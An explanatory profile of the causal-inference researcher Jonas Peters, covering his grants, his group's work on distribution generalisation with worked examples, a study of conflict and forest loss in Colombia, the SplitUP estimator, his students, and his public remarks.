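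The book has 288 pages, includes exercises and code that readers can copy, and is free to read online. It is for readers who know some statistics or machine learning, and it can serve as a text for graduate courses, which is how Christina Heinze-Deml used it at ETH. The reading list in ETH Zurich's *Causality* (2020) includes the book and a set of lecture notes by Peters and Meinshausen, and the last week of lectures covered Shimizu's method and invariant causal prediction. Peters and Meinshausen also organised a week-long research workshop with Schölkopf and Thomas Richardson. The Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Foundations and new horizons for causal inference* (2019) describes the workshop as an attempt to unify the field's fragmented mathematical foundations.

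## Professor in Copenhagen and Zürich

In Copenhagen, Peters belonged to the Copenhagen Causality Lab, a group in the mathematics department that works on graphical models, systems that change over time and causal discovery. Niels Richard Hansen, now the lab's contact professor, held a grant from the Danish foundation Villum Fonden for causal inference with incomplete data, and Peters held two grants of his own.

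The first grant, 2.7 million kroner from the Carlsberg Foundation, ran from July 2018 to June 2021. It was a fellowship to help new associate professors build an independent group, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters receives research grant from Carlsberg Foundation* (2017). Peters called his project "Learning by doing". In the Carlsberg Foundation's *Learning by Doing* (2017), he wrote that someone who can ride a bicycle soon learns to ride a tandem, and that he wanted to find mathematical principles that make this kind of transfer possible. He planned to start by comparing how control theory, reinforcement learning and causal inference treat the same problem, since the three fields had little contact. He would then study how to learn from data what stays invariant across environments, and how to use that knowledge when a strategy has to change.

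The second grant, 8.2 million kroner from Villum Fonden for 2018 to 2023, was larger and paid for a small group to work on causal learning in real applications. Peters explained the idea in the University of Copenhagen's *He will tackle the impossible* (2018). Stained fingers predict lung cancer, but the prediction fails in cold places where people wear gloves, and painting over the stains doesn't lower the risk. Smoking is a more stable predictor because it is closer to the cause. Peters wanted to find causes by searching for stable models. Invariant causal prediction already does this, but he wanted to do it with hidden variables and other types of data.

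He hoped eventually to apply such methods to climate change. He and climate scientists in Jena planned to start with a small system that they already understood, made up of radiation, soil moisture and plant activity. He said he did not yet know whether the methods were good enough for the larger questions. In December 2019, six members of the lab, not including Peters, won the Causality for Climate competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Jakobsen, one of the winners, describes the task as working out causal graphs from climate time series.

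### When the causal model is the best predictor

In a December 2018 account of his field, Peters gives the example of a self-driving car that must still recognise pedestrians when green jackets come into fashion a few years after it was trained. This requires distribution generalisation, which means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. A causal formula is a natural candidate for making such predictions, though not always the most accurate one.

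In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) worked out when the causal formula is the best choice. They described the possible changes as interventions on the predictors or on outside variables that influence them. A formula's worst-case error is its largest average squared error under any of these interventions. The best formula, called the minimax solution, is the one with the smallest worst-case error.

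The infection example with an unrecorded second illness, H, shows what this involves. Suppose that an intervention adds a random shift S to the severity of the infection:

X1 = H + A + S

Y = 2·X1 + H + B

H, A and B have variance 1, all the terms on the right are independent with mean 0, and the training data has no shift. The table gives the error of three formulas for predicting the temperature Y from X1.

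| Formula | No shift | Shift of variance 2 | Shift of variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.25·X1 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.5·X1 (ordinary regression) | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

If nothing changes, ordinary regression is best. If the variance of the shift can be up to 2, the minimax solution is the compromise, 2.25·X1, with a worst-case error of 1.75. Larger possible shifts bring the best slope closer to 2, and the causal formula becomes the minimax solution only when the shifts are unlimited. Christiansen and colleagues proved this for linear models with any number of predictors, provided the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction.

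The compromise depends on a correct guess about the future, because the causal formula does better once the variance of the shift exceeds 6. In general, a minimax solution has a worst-case error no higher than the causal formula's over any subset of the interventions the researcher planned for, but it can do worse under other interventions.

The causal formula can also be the best choice when the changes are limited. Suppose one of the possible interventions assigns the severity of the infection at random, so that X1 no longer depends on H. The remainder of the temperature, H + B, is then independent of X1, so no formula based on X1 can have an error below the variance of H + B, which is 2. The causal formula has an error of 2 under every possible intervention, so no formula has a smaller worst-case error. The argument needs only one intervention that randomizes the severity, and it also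 works for nonlinear functions.

### When no method can generalise

The discussion so far has assumed that the equations are known. With only training data, several models may fit equally well but require different predictions after an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues say that generalisation is possible if a single formula can come arbitrarily close to the smallest worst-case error under all of these models at once.

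This usually fails if the researcher cannot identify the causal function. In the infection example with normal noise, data on X1 and Y alone do not determine the slope of 2. An instrumental variable can supply the missing information, as can non-normal noise in some linear models.

Identifying the causal function within the range of the training data is still not enough if the new data lie outside that range. Suppose the training data contain severities from 0 to 5 and the next patients have a severity of 8. Two curves can agree everywhere up to 5 and differ by any amount at 8, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how the curve continues. One such assumption, that the curve becomes a straight line beyond the training range, makes it possible to generalise even to data very far from the training data. The team used this assumption in a method called NILE, which estimates the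 curve with an instrumental variable and then extends it linearly. They proved that the estimate approaches the causal function as the amount of data grows.

The same result gives a reason for the common practice of rotating, cropping or recolouring training pictures in image recognition. In the framework, this widens the range of the predictors, so the program has to extrapolate less.

Generalisation can also fail when the hidden confounder begins to influence the predictor in a new way. Suppose that in the new environment the second illness alone determines the severity of the infection, so that X1 is a fixed multiple of H. The best slope now depends on how much H varies. The training data contain no information about this, because they record only the effects of H. For any slope other than the causal one, models that fit the training data perfectly can make the error arbitrarily large.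 The causal slope has the same error as before, but it is not the best slope.

To exclude such cases, Christiansen and colleagues require that the hidden confounder keep acting on the predictors as it did before, or that at least one intervention remove its influence. Their framework also excludes changes to the equation for the target, such as the one the fever drug caused in the earlier example. A user has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether future changes will stay within these limits.

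### Conflict and forest loss in Colombia

Armed conflict can speed up forest loss, for example when fighters sell timber, or slow it by keeping loggers and investors away. In *Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data*, Christiansen, Baumann and colleagues (2020) studied its effect in Colombia from 2000 to 2018, using satellite records of forest loss and reports of deadly clashes on a grid of squares 10 kilometres wide. Squares with a conflict in a given year lost almost 50 percent more forest than the others, a difference of 0.073 square kilometres (p = 0.002). However, both conflict and forest loss are more common near roads, and comparing squares at similar distances from a road reduced the difference to 0.049 (p = 0.168). The team's method compares each square only with itself, in years with and without conflict, and then averages over the squares. This removes confounding by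 anything that stays constant over time, measured or not, but not by things that change. The estimate became −0.018 (p = 0.578), so the study found no clear national effect. By region, conflict appeared to increase forest loss in La Guajira and Huila and reduce it in Magdalena and Sucre, but the researchers did not correct for testing many regions. If these regional differences are real, they also weaken the national estimate, because it uses only squares that had years both with and without conflict, and those squares represent the country only if conflict has the same effect everywhere.

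### Causes and effects measured on different cells

At ETH, Peters has continued to work on hidden confounders and changing environments. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem from biology. A laboratory modifies many genes and wants to know how gene activity affects, say, a cell's growth. Measuring gene activity often destroys the cell, so for each cell the laboratory knows either the gene activity or the growth, but never both. Researchers face a similar gap when they test cancer drugs on cells and want to link the results to patients who took the same drugs.

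It may seem impossible to relate two quantities that nobody has observed together. But each experimental condition is an environment and, as in the invariance approach to hidden confounders, can serve as an instrumental variable. The usual method for such data then amounts to three simple steps when the environments are equally large:

1. Average the predictor over the cells in each environment where the laboratory measured it.
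2. Average the outcome over the other cells in the same environment.
3. Regress the outcome averages on the predictor averages.

Averaging over the cells in each environment removes the effect of the hidden confounder, because the confounder varies from cell to cell but has the same mean in every environment. With many cells per environment, the estimate approaches the true effect. But modern experiments often have many environments with only a few cells in each, and then the method fails.

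Suppose the true effect is 2, the mean of the predictor varies between environments with variance 1, and single cells vary around this mean with variance 1. The laboratory measures the predictor on two cells per environment. The average of two cells has an error variance of 1/2, so the predictor averages have a variance of 1.5 instead of 1. The regression slope is the covariance of the two sets of averages, which is 2, divided by this variance, or 1.33. With ten cells it would be 1.82. Adding more environments with two cells each makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias.

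The team's remedy, SplitUP, divides the predictor measurements in each environment into two halves. It then multiplies the averages of the two halves instead of squaring the overall average. Both halves have the same true mean, but their errors are independent and cancel over many environments. In the example, the divisor becomes 1 and the slope becomes 2. Schur and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of environments grows, even if the number of cells in each stays the same. A formula that averages over all possible splits avoids the randomness of a single split.

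The method can also handle more predictors than environments if only a few predictors have an effect. It then adds a penalty that sets most of the estimated effects to zero. This works only if no two short lists of causes fit the data equally well. If 10 predictors have an effect, at least 20 environments are necessary, because two lists of 10 causes can differ in up to 20 predictors.

The researchers ran each of three simulations 50 times:

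| Simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 environments, 200 predictors, 10 with an effect, growing number of cells per environment | SplitUP and a simpler method with the same penalty approach the true effects, but the usual method does not |
| 2 predictors, growing number of environments, fixed number of cells in each | Only SplitUP approaches the true effects |
| 100 predictors, 10 with an effect, growing number of environments, fixed number of cells in each | SplitUP has the smallest error as the data grow |

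In the first simulation, the simpler method did somewhat better than SplitUP in small samples, because splitting adds noise and there was little bias to remove. A laboratory with few environments and many cells in each therefore does not need to split. The simulated confounder was very weak, adding 0.0016 to the variance of each predictor, compared with noise that had a variance of about 1. The simulations therefore mainly test the correction for measurement error, while the claim about confounding rests on the proof and on the assumption that the environments affect the outcome only through the measured predictors. A gene modification that changed growth through something the laboratory did not measure would violate this assumption.

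The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. In the conference version, Schur and colleagues add that the estimator also works in standard instrumental-variable problems.

### Students and postdocs

Rune Christiansen, first author of both the framework and the Colombia study, began his doctorate aiming to extend invariance to systems that change over time (University of Copenhagen, *Rune Christiansen, PhD student at SPT*). Hansen co-supervised him (University of Copenhagen, *PhD Defence Rune Christiansen*). Christiansen stayed in the lab as a postdoc (University of Copenhagen, *Rune Christiansen, postdoc*, 2020), and The Org's *Rune Christiansen* lists him at the company Halfspace. The framework is also part of Martin Emil Jakobsen's thesis, *Causality and Generalizability* (2021). Peters worked with Bühlmann again on Jakobsen's last doctoral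 project, which was about learning tree-shaped causal graphs. A third doctoral student, Thams, went to the firm G-Research and has since returned to the university.

Sebastian Weichwald came as a postdoc after a doctorate with Schölkopf, Bühlmann and Joachim Buhmann. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Sebastian Weichwald, postdoc*, he was interested in which variables are suitable for a causal model, a question that most methods of causal discovery do not address.

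At ETH, Peters co-supervises both of his known doctoral students, Schur and Kühne, with machine learning researchers. Schur works on causality and reinforcement learning, the combination Peters had proposed to the Carlsberg Foundation. Kühne works on causality and distribution generalisation. Von Kügelgen, a postdoc, wrote his thesis on recovering causal variables from raw data such as images.

| Name | Position and co-supervisor | Period | Later post |
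|---|---|---|---|
| Rune Christiansen | Doctorate, Copenhagen, with Niels Richard Hansen | July 2017 to June 2020 | Postdoc in Copenhagen, then senior data scientist at Halfspace |
| Martin Emil Jakobsen | Doctorate, Copenhagen | Defence in November 2021 | Data scientist |
| Nikolaj Thams | Doctorate, Copenhagen | Doctoral student in April 2020 | Researcher at G-Research, then assistant professor in Copenhagen |
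| Sebastian Weichwald | Postdoc, Copenhagen | From September 2019 | Associate professor in Copenhagen |
| Julius von Kügelgen | Postdoc, ETH | From March 2024 | |
| Felix Schur | Doctorate, ETH, with Andreas Krause | In progress | |
| Linus Kühne | Doctorate, ETH, with Fanny Yang | Since October 2025 | |

Peters has also supervised people at earlier stages. Mogensen wrote a master's thesis on additive noise models with him in Copenhagen. Freni was his scientific assistant in Zürich and then joined the Copenhagen lab for a doctorate with Weichwald and Leonard Henckel. Niklas Pfister, who co-authored both the 2020 framework and the 2026 paper, was an associate professor in the Copenhagen lab. He now works on the security of generative AI applications at Lakera AI.

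### Public statements

Peters has told several audiences that predicting a system and changing it are different tasks. In the 2018 account, he gives the example of two genes that predict a trait equally well, although only one causes it. He wrote that anyone who ignores causality can only answer "I do not know" when asked what deleting a gene will do.

When students chose him for the teaching prize that year, he told the University Post that people who want to improve public health or explain climate change "need more than just statistics". He also said that students need some freedom to decide which theories they find useful, and that teachers shouldn't have to describe next year's course before they have taught this year's. When he received the Danish silver medal in 2021, he told the University of Copenhagen that research was "a privilege" and that he saw the award as a sign that causal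 inference is important. He didn't take a position on AI safety, risk or regulation in any of these statements.

He has been more cautious about how far the methods have come. The 2018 account reports increasingly promising results on real data, but says that researchers still need to better understand how the algorithms behave when their assumptions are wrong. In the interview about the Villum grant, he said that causal discovery was just beginning. He said that the basic principle behind the successful prediction methods of the day was 30 years old, and that progress had come from small changes to the models, faster algorithms and more data. He hoped that in 30 years causal discovery would be reliable enough to use in practice.
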